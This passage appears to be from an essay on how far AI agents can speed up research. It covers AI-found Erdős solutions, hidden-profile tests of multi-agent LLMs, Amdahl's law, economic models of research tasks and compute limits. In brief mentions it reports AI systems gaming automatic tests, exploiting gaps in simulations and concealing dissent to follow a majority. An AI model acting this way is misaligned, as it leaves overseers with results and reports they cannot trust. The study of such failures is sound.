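These studies are hard to reconcile with some mathematicians' view that OpenAI's October proofs were original. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer says that OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart" both used a favourite technique of his, which replaces one kind of geometric space with an object from a distant branch of mathematics. He calls both solutions deeply creative. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) writes of "clever new ideas" in all 372 papers and expects mathematicians who understand these ideas to find many more uses for them.

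One reason for the difference is that the studies tested whether agents propose varied questions, while the mathematics searches gave each agent a different question written by a person. When agents work on separate problems, the crowding exponent stays close to 1 even for identical copies, until they run out of problems they can solve.

A narrow range of ideas also matters less when Lean can check the proofs. An agent can try a familiar combination of methods on a thousand problems and keep the few proofs that pass. Biologists can't do this with the leads from the mouse brains, because each one needs its own experiment. Combining known methods can also produce major results. The most striking paper in the October release showed that certain zeros of the Riemann zeta function cannot lie in part of the region where mathematicians had been unable to rule them out. These zeros determine how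 regularly prime numbers are spaced. The paper does develop a new technical tool, but it describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. Four other papers in the release build on this one.

The studies of ideas also used weaker models, GPT-5.4 and small open models, than the ones behind the autumn's proofs, so they may underestimate what the best agents can do. But more capable models won't necessarily bring more variety. In Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, an interview from before those proofs, the mathematician Daniel Litt says that the few models good at mathematics tend to solve the same problems, while people differ much more in their approaches. He says that a mathematician he considers better than himself may still be unable to prove something he can.

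## Problems held up by scattered information

Open mathematics problems suit AI agents partly because a proof needs no facts beyond published mathematics. Many other problems stay unsolved because a necessary fact hasn't reached the people working on them. Adding workers who also lack that fact may achieve nothing.

Suppose patients on one hospital ward keep catching the same infection, and nobody knows why. Perhaps nobody has spent the hours needed to go through the ward's records. Perhaps the explanation follows from two published papers, one about a bacterium and one about drainpipes, that nobody has read together. A cleaner may have noticed that one sink overflows at weekends but not told a doctor. Or the bacterium may live in a pipe that nobody has sampled.

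Two questions distinguish these cases. Would adding workers help if they could use only the information the current workers can use? Would pooling everyone's information help without adding workers?

| What is missing | More workers, same information | Pooled information, same workers |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | helps | doesn't help |
| A link between published facts | helps | helps |
| A private or unwritten fact | doesn't help | helps |
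| An observation nobody has made | doesn't help | doesn't help |

Anyone can look up the two papers, so extra readers make it more likely that somebody connects them. Giving both papers to one doctor also works. The doctors can learn what the cleaner knows only if people pool their information. If nobody has sampled the pipe, somebody has to do it. Real problems often combine these cases. Here, the cleaner's remark would help the doctors decide which pipe to sample.

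### Fish oil and Raynaud's disease

The standard example of unconnected published facts comes from Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago. In Raynaud's disease, the blood vessels in the fingers and toes narrow sharply in the cold and cut off the blood supply. In 1986 Swanson put together two groups of medical articles:

1. Articles on fish oil reported that it makes blood less thick, makes platelets less likely to clump together and reduces the narrowing of blood vessels.
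2. Articles on Raynaud's disease reported that patients tend to have thicker blood, platelets that clump more easily and vessels that narrow too readily.

Two sets of papers, read together, suggested that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's, which nobody had proposed in print. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) explains that such links go unnoticed because scientific communities read different journals and use different terms. Swanson's method, now known as the ABC model, infers that A may affect C if one set of papers links A to B and another links B to C. *Finding New Connections between Concepts from Medline Database Incorporating Domain Knowledge* (2026) describes how a program can search for such links by collecting the important phrases that papers on A share with papers on C.

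Doctors at Albany Medical College soon tested fish oil on 32 patients, who took 12 capsules a day of either fish oil or olive oil. According to *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989), the median time before an attack in the cold rose from 31 to 47 minutes after six weeks on fish oil. Only people with primary Raynaud's, the form that isn't caused by another disease, benefited. Five of the 11 in this group who took fish oil no longer had an attack when the doctors tried to provoke one, compared with one of the nine who took olive oil.

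In the journal letter *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources*, Swanson (1989) cited the trial as support for the method. But *The efficacy of complementary and alternative medicine in the treatment of Raynaud's* (2009) reviewed 20 randomized trials, three of them on essential fatty acids, and found no significant benefit from any nutritional supplement. Most of the trials were old and poorly done, so the review doesn't rule out a benefit, and Swanson's connection remained uncertain more than twenty years after he made it.

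The conclusion can be wrong even when both published facts are correct. For example, thick blood might accompany Raynaud's without causing the attacks, in which case thinning it would not help. There are also far too many possible links to test them all. If the literature connects fish oil to 100 bodily changes and each change to 100 diseases, fish oil alone has 10,000 two-step paths. Agents can list them all within hours, but most will be meaningless, and each promising one needs a trial.

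### Answers that mathematicians had lost

Links between published facts are more useful in mathematics, because a reader can check them without an experiment. In an example from *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), the statistician Nikita Zhivotovskiy and colleagues had proved a theorem about covering a shape with a small set of points. When asked for similar results, GPT-5 reasoned for eight minutes and pointed to a paper from 2000 on choosing among options with several competing goals. The paper's proof used essentially the same kind of covering under another name, though its topic seemed unrelated at first. Zhivotovskiy's group then extended their theorem and improved the older paper's bounds for an important class of cases.

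In the same collection, Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke describe asking GPT-5 to find published solutions to the Erdős problems that a public website listed as open. The site listed 685 open problems at the end of October 2025. GPT-5 found complete solutions to ten and significant partial results on ten more. Sellke had recently joined OpenAI, according to Scientific American, but anyone can look up the references.

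The details show how a solution gets lost:

- Problem 339 appeared in a 100-page paper that about 700 later works cite, and one of those works contained the answer.
- The paper that settles problem 515 proves something more general in different vocabulary, and mentions neither Erdős nor the problem.
- The answer to problem 1043 is a side comment between two theorems, and most of the work behind it is in an earlier paper in German.

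A mathematician using a search engine has to guess which words the lost paper contains, while GPT-5 could start from the statement of the problem. For a partial result on problem 750, it also supplied a short missing step between what the old paper proved and what Erdős had asked.

In January, *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reported a search through 700 of the open Erdős problems. It counted 13 as settled, five by apparently new solutions and eight by solutions already in print. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (August) and *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (November 2026) both later put the new solutions at four, and Quanta counts nine as already in print. On those figures, nine problems were still listed as open only because nobody had connected them to a published answer. The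 other four had probably received little effort, since Feng and colleagues conclude that the problems had stayed open through "obscurity rather than difficulty".

That explanation doesn't cover every Erdős problem that AI has solved. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) also describes many of them as forgotten questions with routine solutions, but lists three exceptions, including the unit distance conjecture. Mathematicians knew that problem well and had access to the relevant literature.

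AI can also reproduce a published result without identifying its source. Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan asked GPT-5 a question in coding theory that had interested them for years. After several wrong attempts, it produced an elegant proof of half the answer, and they found the other half themselves. They then learned that Noga Alon had published the full answer nearly three years earlier, with the same proof GPT-5 had given. A fresh query to GPT-5 Pro found Alon's paper. Feng and colleagues call this risk "subconscious plagiarism".

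People made similar mistakes with AI's help. On Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto, now a Cambridge undergraduate, posted what he and Liam Price believed was the first Erdős problem that an AI had solved on its own. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it in 1977. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that Problem 397 was nearly identical to a question in a 2012 exam for choosing China's Olympiad team. It also reports that training a model to use web search greatly reduced invented references. The remaining errors, such as citing a real paper for a theorem it doesn't contain, were harder to spot.

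### Local knowledge and prices

Reading can't reveal a fact that nobody has published. The classic account of such facts is Friedrich Hayek's essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), which argues against central planning of the economy. Hayek argued that much useful knowledge concerns particular times and places, and that only the people on the spot have it. For example, a shipping agent may know which cargo ships are about to sail half empty. A planning office can't collect all such facts before they go out of date.

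Hayek argued that prices let people act on facts they don't know. Suppose a tin mine closes. The price of tin rises, and manufacturers worldwide use less of it. They would do the same if somebody had found a profitable new use for tin, and they don't need to know which happened.

Prices help research much less. A higher tin price gives a manufacturer a reason to look for a substitute, but it doesn't show which alloys other companies have already tried and rejected. Researchers need to learn what others know, and most failed experiments have no market price.

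A planner with a million agents could read far more reports than any office in 1945, which removes one of Hayek's obstacles. But people never write down most local facts, and they sometimes profit from keeping them secret.

### Groups that discuss what everyone knows

Even people in the same room who want the same outcome often fail to pool what they know. In 1985 the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus gave groups of four students information about three candidates for student president. When every member had all the information, most groups chose the best candidate. In other groups, Stasser and Titus divided that candidate's strengths among the members, and most of these groups chose somebody else. Psychologists call this arrangement a *hidden profile*, because members can identify the best choice only by combining their information.

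For example, three managers might have to choose between two suppliers. Supplier A has seven advantages and supplier B has four. All three managers know B's four advantages and one of A's. Each also knows two more of A's advantages that the others don't. Each manager therefore counts three advantages for A and four for B, and prefers B. If they shared everything they knew, A would win seven to four.

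Discussion may not correct the mistake, because a fact that more people know has more chances to come up. If each person who knows a fact mentions it with probability p, then

chance that the group hears it = 1 − (1 − p)^n

where n is the number of people who know it. With p = 0.3, the group hears a given fact 66% of the time if all three managers know it and 30% of the time if only one does. On average, the discussion brings up about 2.5 advantages of A and 2.6 of B, so it sounds like a close contest. In a group of ten, the chance of hearing a fact that everyone knows rises to 97%, while the chance for a fact that one person knows stays at 30%. Unless people speak up more, larger groups hear proportionally even more of what they already knew.

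Real discussions can go worse than this calculation suggests, because people also give more weight to facts that several members confirm. A 2012 review by Lu, Yuan and McLeod of 65 such experiments found that groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members all had full information.

### The same test for AI agents

*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) turns the hidden profile into HiddenBench, a 65-task test for AI. In one task, four agents decide where to send people during an emergency. All of them know that West City has a bridge and supplies, East Town has a tunnel and shelter, and a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. Each agent also has one private clue, but nobody tells the agents that their information differs. The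 clues are that the river is just below the bridge, a dam upstream is about to release water, a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and a fire is blocking the truck. Together they rule out the bridge and count against the tunnel, which leaves the driveway to North Hill.

Across 15 models, mostly from 2025, teams chose correctly 30.1% of the time after discussion, compared with 80.7% for single agents that had all the facts. Li and colleagues also gave three of the tasks to groups of people.

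| | Before discussion | After discussion | With all facts from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |

GPT-4.1 did better than people when it had all the facts and worse when it had to get them from colleagues. Discussion closed about half of the gap between partial and full information for people, and less than a third of it for GPT-4.1. Results varied widely between models. The best team, running Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 67% on the full set of tasks, while GPT-5 Nano gained nothing from discussion.

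To find out whether the agents had failed to share facts or failed to use them, Li and colleagues changed how the agents communicated on 18 of the tasks.

| Method | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 4% | 17% |
| Another agent summarises each round | 24% | 71% |
| Each agent shares one or two facts and one doubt, then all vote | 80% | 73% |
| Software reveals every agent's facts in the first round | 93% | 98% |

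The agents could use the facts once they had them, so the main problem was that they didn't share them. Telling them to share everything helped much less than having software do it for them. In a separate test on three tasks, the instruction to share raised GPT-4.1's score only to 47%. The gains for Gemini 2.5 Flash may be exaggerated, since its teams had scored 55% in ordinary discussion on the full set of tasks.

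Larger teams generally gained less from discussion, which added 35 percentage points for teams of three and less than one point for teams of seven. But each team size had its own tasks, usually only five to seven, so the decline may partly reflect harder tasks. Li and colleagues also screened most of the tasks, keeping only those that GPT-4.1 usually failed with partial information and solved with all of it, so HiddenBench doesn't measure how often real projects contain hidden profiles.

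Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, offer an explanation based on what agents do when they disagree with the majority. With probability c, such an agent states the majority's answer instead of its own. If it does, it then adopts that answer privately with probability a. Agents that state their own answer may reconsider after seeing others dissent, and γ is the net rate at which this moves them towards the correct answer. When only a few agents are right, their number is multiplied in each round by

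1 − c·a + (1 − c)·γ

The correct minority grows if this exceeds 1, which happens when c is below a critical value:

c* = γ / (γ + a)

With γ = 0.6 and a = 0.5, the critical value is about 0.55. If agents hide their disagreement 30% of the time, the correct minority grows by 27% per round. If they hide it 80% of the time, the minority shrinks by 28% per round and the team settles on the wrong answer.

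In tests of nine models, teams gained less from discussion the further they were above their critical value. Telling the models to answer honestly helped, while telling them to value cohesion did harm. Discussion also helped more when the researchers switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning. Reasoning models often stated their disagreement, but they adopted the majority's answer more readily and tended to share only evidence that supported their current view. The agents could reveal at most one clue per round and couldn't argue freely, so the result may not apply to ordinary conversation.

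AI has also helped people share information. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), human groups revealed more private information when an AI facilitator addressed the whole group. But *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which an AI facilitator increased sharing without improving decisions. The paper's own AI model gave more weight to facts labelled as known to more members.

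One advantage agents have over people is that a company can copy everything in one agent's files to another, which it can't do with a person's memory. Copying takes almost no effort when four agents have one clue each. But if a thousand agents each have 50,000 tokens of notes, the pool contains 50 million tokens, far more than one agent can read at once. Somebody must then choose what to pass on, and can leave out the one fact that matters.

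### A data centre cut off from the economy

Some knowledge is hard to share even for a person who wants to. *Tacit knowledge* is knowledge that people use but can't fully put into words, such as how to ride a bicycle. It matters in laboratories too. In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins studied scientists trying to copy a new type of laser. Nobody succeeded from written sources alone, and everyone who succeeded had been in personal contact with people who had already made one work.

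Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that missing knowledge of this kind would hold back even a data centre full of very able AI researchers. Some forecasts expect such systems to automate AI research and soon afterwards surpass people at everything else, with little contact with the outside world. Reed's argument against this has several steps:

1. AI becomes good at what it can practise.
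2. For most work, the available text describes the task but doesn't record anyone doing it. Reed compares this to learning chess from commentary without seeing any games.
3. More efficient learning can't help where the relevant data don't exist.
4. Simulations can't fill the gap, because the systems would need to know what success looks like in a field they don't yet understand.
5. The data must therefore come from using AI throughout the economy, which takes time.

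Programming is an exception, because the text of a program is the work itself, but automatic tests can still mislead. Reed notes that on a well-known set of software repairs, the programs' maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that pass automatic grading. The essay's title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. An isolated system might keep improving its test scores without getting better at the real work.

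Reed warns readers that the claims are bombastic and admits that some are guesses. The autumn's mathematical proofs don't refute them, because mathematics, like programming, is done in text and can be checked inside the data centre, in this case with Lean. The most doubtful step is the claim that practice at one task transfers so little to others. Reed acknowledges that training by trial and error may generalize better than the essay assumes.

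The argument also combines two kinds of missing information. A factory's maintenance records already exist, and an AI company could get them by agreement. But nobody knows how customers will react to a product that has never been on sale. Reed relates this second kind to Hayek, since people reveal such preferences only through what they do. Pooling records won't supply them, so somebody has to sell the product to find out.

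AI agents in a data centre can be given access to scattered information. A laboratory can share its instrument logs and failed experiments with them, as PerturbAI did with its mouse-brain measurements. Agents can interview a thousand technicians in an afternoon and ask each one the same follow-up questions. If copies of one model work in a thousand factories, a company could combine their records so that each copy can use what any of them has found. A human engineer who moves between factories takes only part of what they have learned with them, and tells colleagues even less.

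All of this is compatible with Reed's view, because Reed argues that AI needs contact with the economy, not that such contact is impossible. The disagreement is about how long making contact will take. Agents could get existing records as soon as the owners agree to share them. Tacit skills take longer, because a technician can't answer a question about something they do without noticing. Cameras and sensors may capture part of such a skill, and an agent with a robot could practise the rest. The HiddenBench results also give some reason to doubt that agents will ask the right questions unprompted. Strong teams did probe for missing facts, but weaker ones agreed on an answer before those facts came up.

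### Consent, secrecy and incentives

AI labour has its greatest advantage over people when the facts are published but scattered and a link between them is easy to check. One agent can read German papers from the 1950s and recognise a familiar idea under an unfamiliar name, and thousands of agents can do this for every open problem in a field. Human groups would need many specialists who talk to each other, and nobody would pay them to search for answers to obscure questions. AI also does well on problems that need only more effort, as long as somebody can verify the results.

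When solving a problem requires a private fact, access to that fact matters more than the number of workers. One doctor who talks to a hospital ward's cleaner may solve a problem that a million AI agents can't solve by reading the ward's medical records.

The owners of private facts often have good reasons not to share them. Suppose a drug company knows that a certain approach fails. Publishing this would save ten competitors $1 million each but cost the company $2 million by shrinking its lead. The industry would be $8 million better off, but the company has no reason to publish unless somebody pays it more than $2 million. Selling the information is also hard, because buyers can't judge what it is worth until they have seen it, and then they no longer need to buy it. A hospital that would gladly share patients' records may still need the patients' consent. Researchers also have reason to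 be cautious after the dispute over unpublished work that a Copenhagen team had shared with Claude.

Reed expects owners of such data to have far more bargaining power than they realise, and suggests that Europe, with its long history in science and industry, may benefit. AI companies could instead enter an industry and generate their own records, though Reed thinks this would take a lot of time and money.

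Agents might make some of these bargains easier. Two companies could let an agent read both sets of confidential records and report only whether they contain a useful match, then delete the agent and everything it wrote. A human consultant would still remember what they had read. The companies would still have to trust whoever runs the agent, and they may hesitate if that is an AI company with its own research projects.

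## Steps that extra workers cannot shorten

Even if the doctors on the hospital ward had every other relevant fact, they would still have to wait a day or two for bacteria from the drainpipe to grow in a laboratory dish. Adding more doctors would not make the bacteria grow faster. Choosing a treatment based on the result is a *serial step*, one that cannot start until an earlier step has finished.

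### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl described a limit on how much extra processors can speed up a program. The same arithmetic applies to workers. Suppose that n workers can divide a fraction p of a project evenly, while the rest takes as long as it would with one worker. If one worker needs one unit of time for the whole project, n workers need 1 − p for the serial part and p/n for the rest, so

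speed-up = 1/((1 − p) + p/n)

| Share that workers can divide | 10 workers | 100 workers | 1,000 workers | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |

If 90% of a project can be divided among workers, adding more of them cannot make it more than ten times faster, because the remaining tenth still takes as long as before. This calculation leaves out coordination costs, so real teams gain less.

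It also assumes that extra workers do not shorten the serial part. This limits people more than AI, because a company can't make a mathematician think ten times faster, but it can run AI agents faster if it runs fewer of them. Faster agents shorten the serial part if it consists of reasoning, but not if it consists of waiting for bacteria to grow.

Amdahl's law concerns finishing a fixed project sooner. In *The Novelty Bottleneck*, Liang (2026) points to the counterargument, known as Gustafson's law, that extra workers can take on more work in the same time. Suppose a ten-month project consists of one month of planning by one person and nine months of work that any number of people can share. A team of 100 could do 901 worker-months of work in those ten months, about 90 times what one person could do. This helps a laboratory with thousands of similar problems to solve, but not one waiting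 for a single answer.

### The longest chain of steps

Few projects split neatly into a serial part and a divisible part. Usually some steps depend on others and some don't, as in this plan for testing a new battery material:

- choose a recipe (1 week) → make a sample (2 weeks) → test how it wears (6 weeks) → analyse the results (1 week)
- choose a recipe → write the analysis software (4 weeks) → analyse the results
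- choose a recipe → read earlier studies (3 weeks) → analyse the results

The six steps add up to 17 weeks of work for one person. Two people can finish in ten weeks if one makes and tests the sample while the other writes the software and reads the studies. A third person saves no time, because the top row alone takes ten weeks. Project managers call this longest chain the *critical path*. For any number of workers n,

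time needed ≥ the larger of (total work / n) and (longest chain)

The greatest possible speed-up is therefore the total work divided by the longest chain, here 17/10, or 1.7.

*Predictable Swarm Scaling* (Chai, 2026) simulates agent teams on much larger graphs of this kind. Each step is an attempt to improve a recipe, such as a method for training a language model. A typical graph has 723 steps in 17 layers. Each step modifies a recipe from the layer above, and some steps also merge changes from other recipes. An agent can't start a step until the team has finished all the steps it builds on. The deepest steps take ten times as long as the first. Whenever an agent runs out of steps that are ready, a coordinator starts a new agent on a step that is ready.

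Chai scores teams by the share of steps they finish and by the best recipe they find. The rules for building the graphs limit how fast any team can work. If the first step takes one unit of time, a typical graph contains about 3,000 units of work, and a chain of steps from top to bottom takes about 94. Even an unlimited number of agents would finish the graph only a little over 30 times as fast as one agent. The best recipe tends to lie 94% of the way down, so a team needs about 84 units of time to reach it, however many agents it has.

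Extra agents can still try more variations in each layer. About five in six variations near the top improve on their parent, but only about one in three does in the deepest layer, so having several agents try different variations helps more in the deeper layers. Separate teams can also start from scratch in different directions. A typical graph's best recipe scores 0.83 on Chai's scale, and only about one graph in six contains a recipe that scores 0.95 or more. If four teams each explore their own graph fully, the chance that at least one finds such a recipe is 1 − (5/6)⁴, or about 52%.

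Chai matched the graphs to two real searches for training methods, one for language models and one for image generators. Other kinds of research may have very different graphs. A record of past work can also make the longest chain look more necessary than it was, because the record includes every intermediate recipe that the searchers built on, and a better researcher might have skipped several of them.

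### When AI takes over only some of the tasks

Amdahl's law also has a counterpart in economics. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, models research as a set of tasks, such as forming a hypothesis, running an experiment and analysing the data. The effect of AI depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how strongly the slowest tasks hold back the rest. If r is the output on each task, then

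rate of progress = constant × (average of r^θ over all tasks)^(1/θ)

The number θ is negative, and lower values mean stronger bottlenecks. At θ = −1 the formula is a harmonic mean, the kind of average used in Amdahl's law. If two equally important tasks both start at 1 and one of them improves without limit, the harmonic mean only rises from 1 towards 2.

Jones then works out how much faster progress becomes when AI improves and the research budget stays the same. At θ = −1, the rate of progress is multiplied by

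1 / (h·(1 − s) + g·s/√M)²

Here s is the share of spending that went to machines at the start, h is the share of their current tasks that people keep, M is the factor by which machines' productivity rises, and g is the factor by which the number of tasks they perform grows. In rich countries about two thirds of research spending goes to labour, so Jones uses s = 1/3. In the main example machines perform half of all tasks at the start, so g = 2 − h.

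Suppose AI takes over half of people's tasks and machines become 100 times more productive. Then h = 0.5 and g = 1.5, the two terms in the bracket are 0.333 and 0.05, and progress is 6.8 times as fast. The table gives other cases.

| Share of people's tasks that AI takes over | Machines 10 times better | 100 times better | Infinitely better |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.25 |
| 25% | 2.5 | 3.4 | 4 |
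| 50% | 4.1 | 6.8 | 9 |
| 90% | 14 | 59 | 225 |

In this model, if AI takes over none of people's tasks, even infinitely good machines make progress only 2.25 times as fast. That gain is the product of two factors of 1.5. The first is the Amdahl effect, since removing the third of the work that machines do speeds up the whole. The second comes from spending the money saved on more human labour. A million brilliant agents in a data centre can't make progress ten times as fast unless they take over slightly more than half of the tasks people do now.

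The figures could be too high, because research machines include microscopes and particle accelerators as well as computers. If AI improves only half of what machines do and takes over none of the work people do, the limit falls from 2.25 to 1.44.

These figures could also be too low, because they depend heavily on θ. Jones cites an earlier study of hundreds of scientific and technical fields that estimated θ at about −1 in the median field. But that study measured how the contributions of different people combine, and machines may combine with people differently. Jones also notes that a computer can do in a minute a statistical calculation that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not sped up by nearly as much. The model applies best to one field at a time. In pure mathematics, for example, nearly every task is reasoning, so AI could take over almost all of them.

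### Computing power for AI experiments

AI research also consists largely of reasoning and programming, but researchers have to train models to find out whether their ideas work. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports March 2024 interviews with five researchers from leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine that their company had replaced each employee with 30 digital copies that think 30 times as fast, a 900-fold increase in cognitive labour. In this scenario, the company had enough chips to run the copies, but its computing power for experiments kept growing at the usual rate.

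The researchers estimated that progress would be between 2 and 20 times as fast. Most saw the time experiments take to run as the main limit, and one said that experiments were already queuing for chips. If a 900-fold increase in labour makes progress 2 to 20 times as fast, the crowding exponent in the growth equation is between 0.10 and 0.44. These estimates are weak evidence because they are guesses from five people, whom Forethought recruited through its own contacts.

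Much of the disagreement is about how far labour can replace experiments. The table shows why this matters. It applies Jones's formula to a case where progress depends equally on labour and computing power, but only labour increases.

| θ | Progress with 900 times the labour | Progress with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 times as fast | 2 times |
| −0.25 | 8 times | 16 times |
| 0 | 30 times | no limit |
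| 0.5 | 240 times | no limit |

On these assumptions, the researchers' range corresponds to a θ between −1 and just below 0. Positive values mean that labour is a good substitute for computing power. θ is hard to measure from a company's records if its staff and chip supply have grown together.

The researchers described several ways in which more thought could save computing power. Agents could watch every experiment and stop the unpromising ones early. They could remove subtle mistakes, including experiments that answer the wrong question. They could also run many more small experiments, which are limited mainly by the time needed to program them. But some methods fail in small models and work in large ones. For example, training on human feedback may not have improved GPT-2, though it worked well for GPT-3. The researchers also disagreed about how much the choice of experiments could be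 improved. One thought that random variation in results limits how well even the best judge can choose, while another thought that a few experiments are worth far more than the rest, so choosing well could make a large difference.

Recent data from OpenAI seem to support the pessimists. *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (Naam, 2026) reports that each OpenAI researcher's token use grew by a factor of 124, while the number of experiments each one ran grew by a factor of only 1.6. Naam first made this comparison in a September essay, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026). The data probably come from charts of both quantities in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published three weeks before that essay. The text of *Research acceleration* gives neither multiple, so Naam apparently calculated them from the charts.

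Taken literally, these numbers imply an exponent of 0.10, so doubling the tokens would yield only 7% more experiments. But the 124 figure is misleading because researchers used so few tokens at the start. According to Willison, the chart shows the median researcher spending almost nothing on agents in February and about $600 a day by late August. People did nearly all the work in February, and the token count excludes their work.

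OpenAI also reports that by mid-August its agents worked 3.1 workdays for every human workday. If an agent's workday were worth as much as a person's, total labour would have grown about fourfold since the time when agents did very little. The number of experiments grew 1.6-fold, which would give an exponent of about 0.33. This is only a rough guide, because the number of experiments doesn't measure their quality. OpenAI also says its computing power grew significantly over the period, which could explain some or all of the extra experiments.

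Evidence from Anthropic suggests weaker bottlenecks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that faster growth in training compute does not explain the speed-up and that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. However, the estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. A doubling is also compatible with fairly strong bottlenecks, since it is the lowest speed-up that Forethought's researchers expected.

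Patel (2026) argues in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI research suits today's agents even better than mathematics does. AI companies mainly want to know which changes improve a model, and care much less about why. Agents can therefore make progress by persistently combining known ideas and testing the results. The comparison with mathematics holds for the ideas, but testing a new method on a large model takes far more computing power than checking a proof in Lean.

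### Laboratories, patients and materials

Most sciences also need physical evidence, which has to come from outside a data centre. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026), which draws on work at Los Alamos National Laboratory, notes that work in mathematics and parts of theoretical computer science can be done entirely on a computer. In other fields, it argues, physical evidence and the choice of what to test become the scarce resources once reasoning is abundant.

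Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, a proposal from Google DeepMind, expect that unless laboratory work speeds up too, AI will just move the backlog there. Programs can already predict millions of new crystal structures, but somebody still has to make and measure the materials. Clinical trials are a major reason that the inflation-adjusted cost of developing an approved drug has roughly doubled every nine years, despite great advances in computing.

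AI could even make trials slower. Tomašev and colleagues point out that treatments designed for narrow groups of patients can be tested on fewer people. Suppose a trial needs 400 volunteers and hospitals can recruit 200 a year, so recruitment takes two years. If the treatment suits only a quarter of those patients, recruitment takes eight years, and agents can do little to shorten that except find more volunteers.

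One proposal is to create a market where people and AI scientists trade for scarce resources, such as laboratory time and data. Each AI scientist would have to judge whether a hypothesis is worth the cost of testing it. For example, if a $50,000 experiment has a 2% chance of producing a result worth $1 million, its expected value is only $20,000, so the laboratory should test something else. The market would also put a price on negative results, which would give companies some reason to reveal that an approach had failed.

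Nobody has tried such a market on this scale, and an obvious weakness is that research that benefits everyone a little may have no buyer. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want the market's designers to make sure such work gets funding. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* instead favours having public funders run computing clusters and automated laboratories as shared facilities, like telescopes. Either arrangement could direct laboratory time to better experiments, but a given experiment would still take just as long.

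Simulation can replace some experiments. If a simulation screens out most of the failures in the example, so that 10% of the remaining hypotheses succeed, the expected value of each test rises to $100,000 and the experiment becomes worthwhile. Tomašev and colleagues recommend using simulations as filters but not as the final test. Simulations leave out parts of reality, and agents are good at finding solutions that work only because of those omissions. Existing data, such as hospital records, can also narrow the choice of hypotheses, but usually can't establish what causes what.

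Automated laboratories can sometimes turn serial steps into parallel ones. Suppose a chemist plans three experiments in a row, and each yes-or-no result determines the next experiment. There is one possible first experiment, two possible second experiments and four possible third ones. A laboratory that ran all seven at once would have the answer after one round instead of three. A sequence of ten would require running 1,023 experiments at once. This works only if experiments are cheap and the laboratory can prepare each one without the earlier results, but cheap robotic labour makes it practical more often.

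AI can already operate some of this equipment. *Import AI 475* (Clark, 2026) describes SciUniverse, a set of 92 tasks in a mostly automated laboratory, such as making a protein without living cells and pressing ceramic pellets. Claude Fable 5.1 passed the most tasks, 45.3%, at an average cost of $41 per task, or about $90 per success. Even an AI that passed every task wouldn't make cells divide faster or show within a week whether a drug is safe to take for ten years.

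### Human direction and checking

People can become the bottleneck too, if agents have to wait for somebody to tell them what to do or check what they have done. Liang models a task as a series of E decisions, of which a fraction ν (the Greek letter nu) is new to the agent, so that a person has to specify the answer. The person also spends some effort per decision on checking the work, correcting errors and dividing up the task:

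human effort = (ν + checking + correcting + dividing) × E

A task twice as large therefore takes twice as much human effort. In Liang's simulations, where specifying one decision takes one unit of effort, a task with 30% new decisions took 0.84 units per decision with an ordinary agent. A better agent that caught most of its own mistakes reduced this to 0.36. With 80% new decisions, the ordinary agent needed 2.0 units per decision, so a person might have been better off working alone.

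Liang treats human input as the serial part of a task in Amdahl's law. If a tenth of the task needs human input, no number of agents can make it more than ten times faster. The simulations illustrate the model but do not test it, and Liang acknowledges that the central result follows almost directly from the assumptions. The result could fail to hold if one instruction settled thousands of later decisions, or if agents learned a person's preferences during the task. Several people can also answer agents' questions at the same time, so human input is not always serial.

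The year's mathematical projects fit the model poorly. In the first formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem, people gave very little direction and Lean did nearly all the checking. Liang names this as an exception. Ordinary research inside AI companies fits the model better. OpenAI reports that over half of its agents' successes on four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote.

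Fourie (2026), in *AI and the Research Team*, models what happens when AI can carry out research but only the leader of the laboratory can judge it. If C is the leader's judgment and X is the amount of work carried out, then

output = C^(1−β) · X^β

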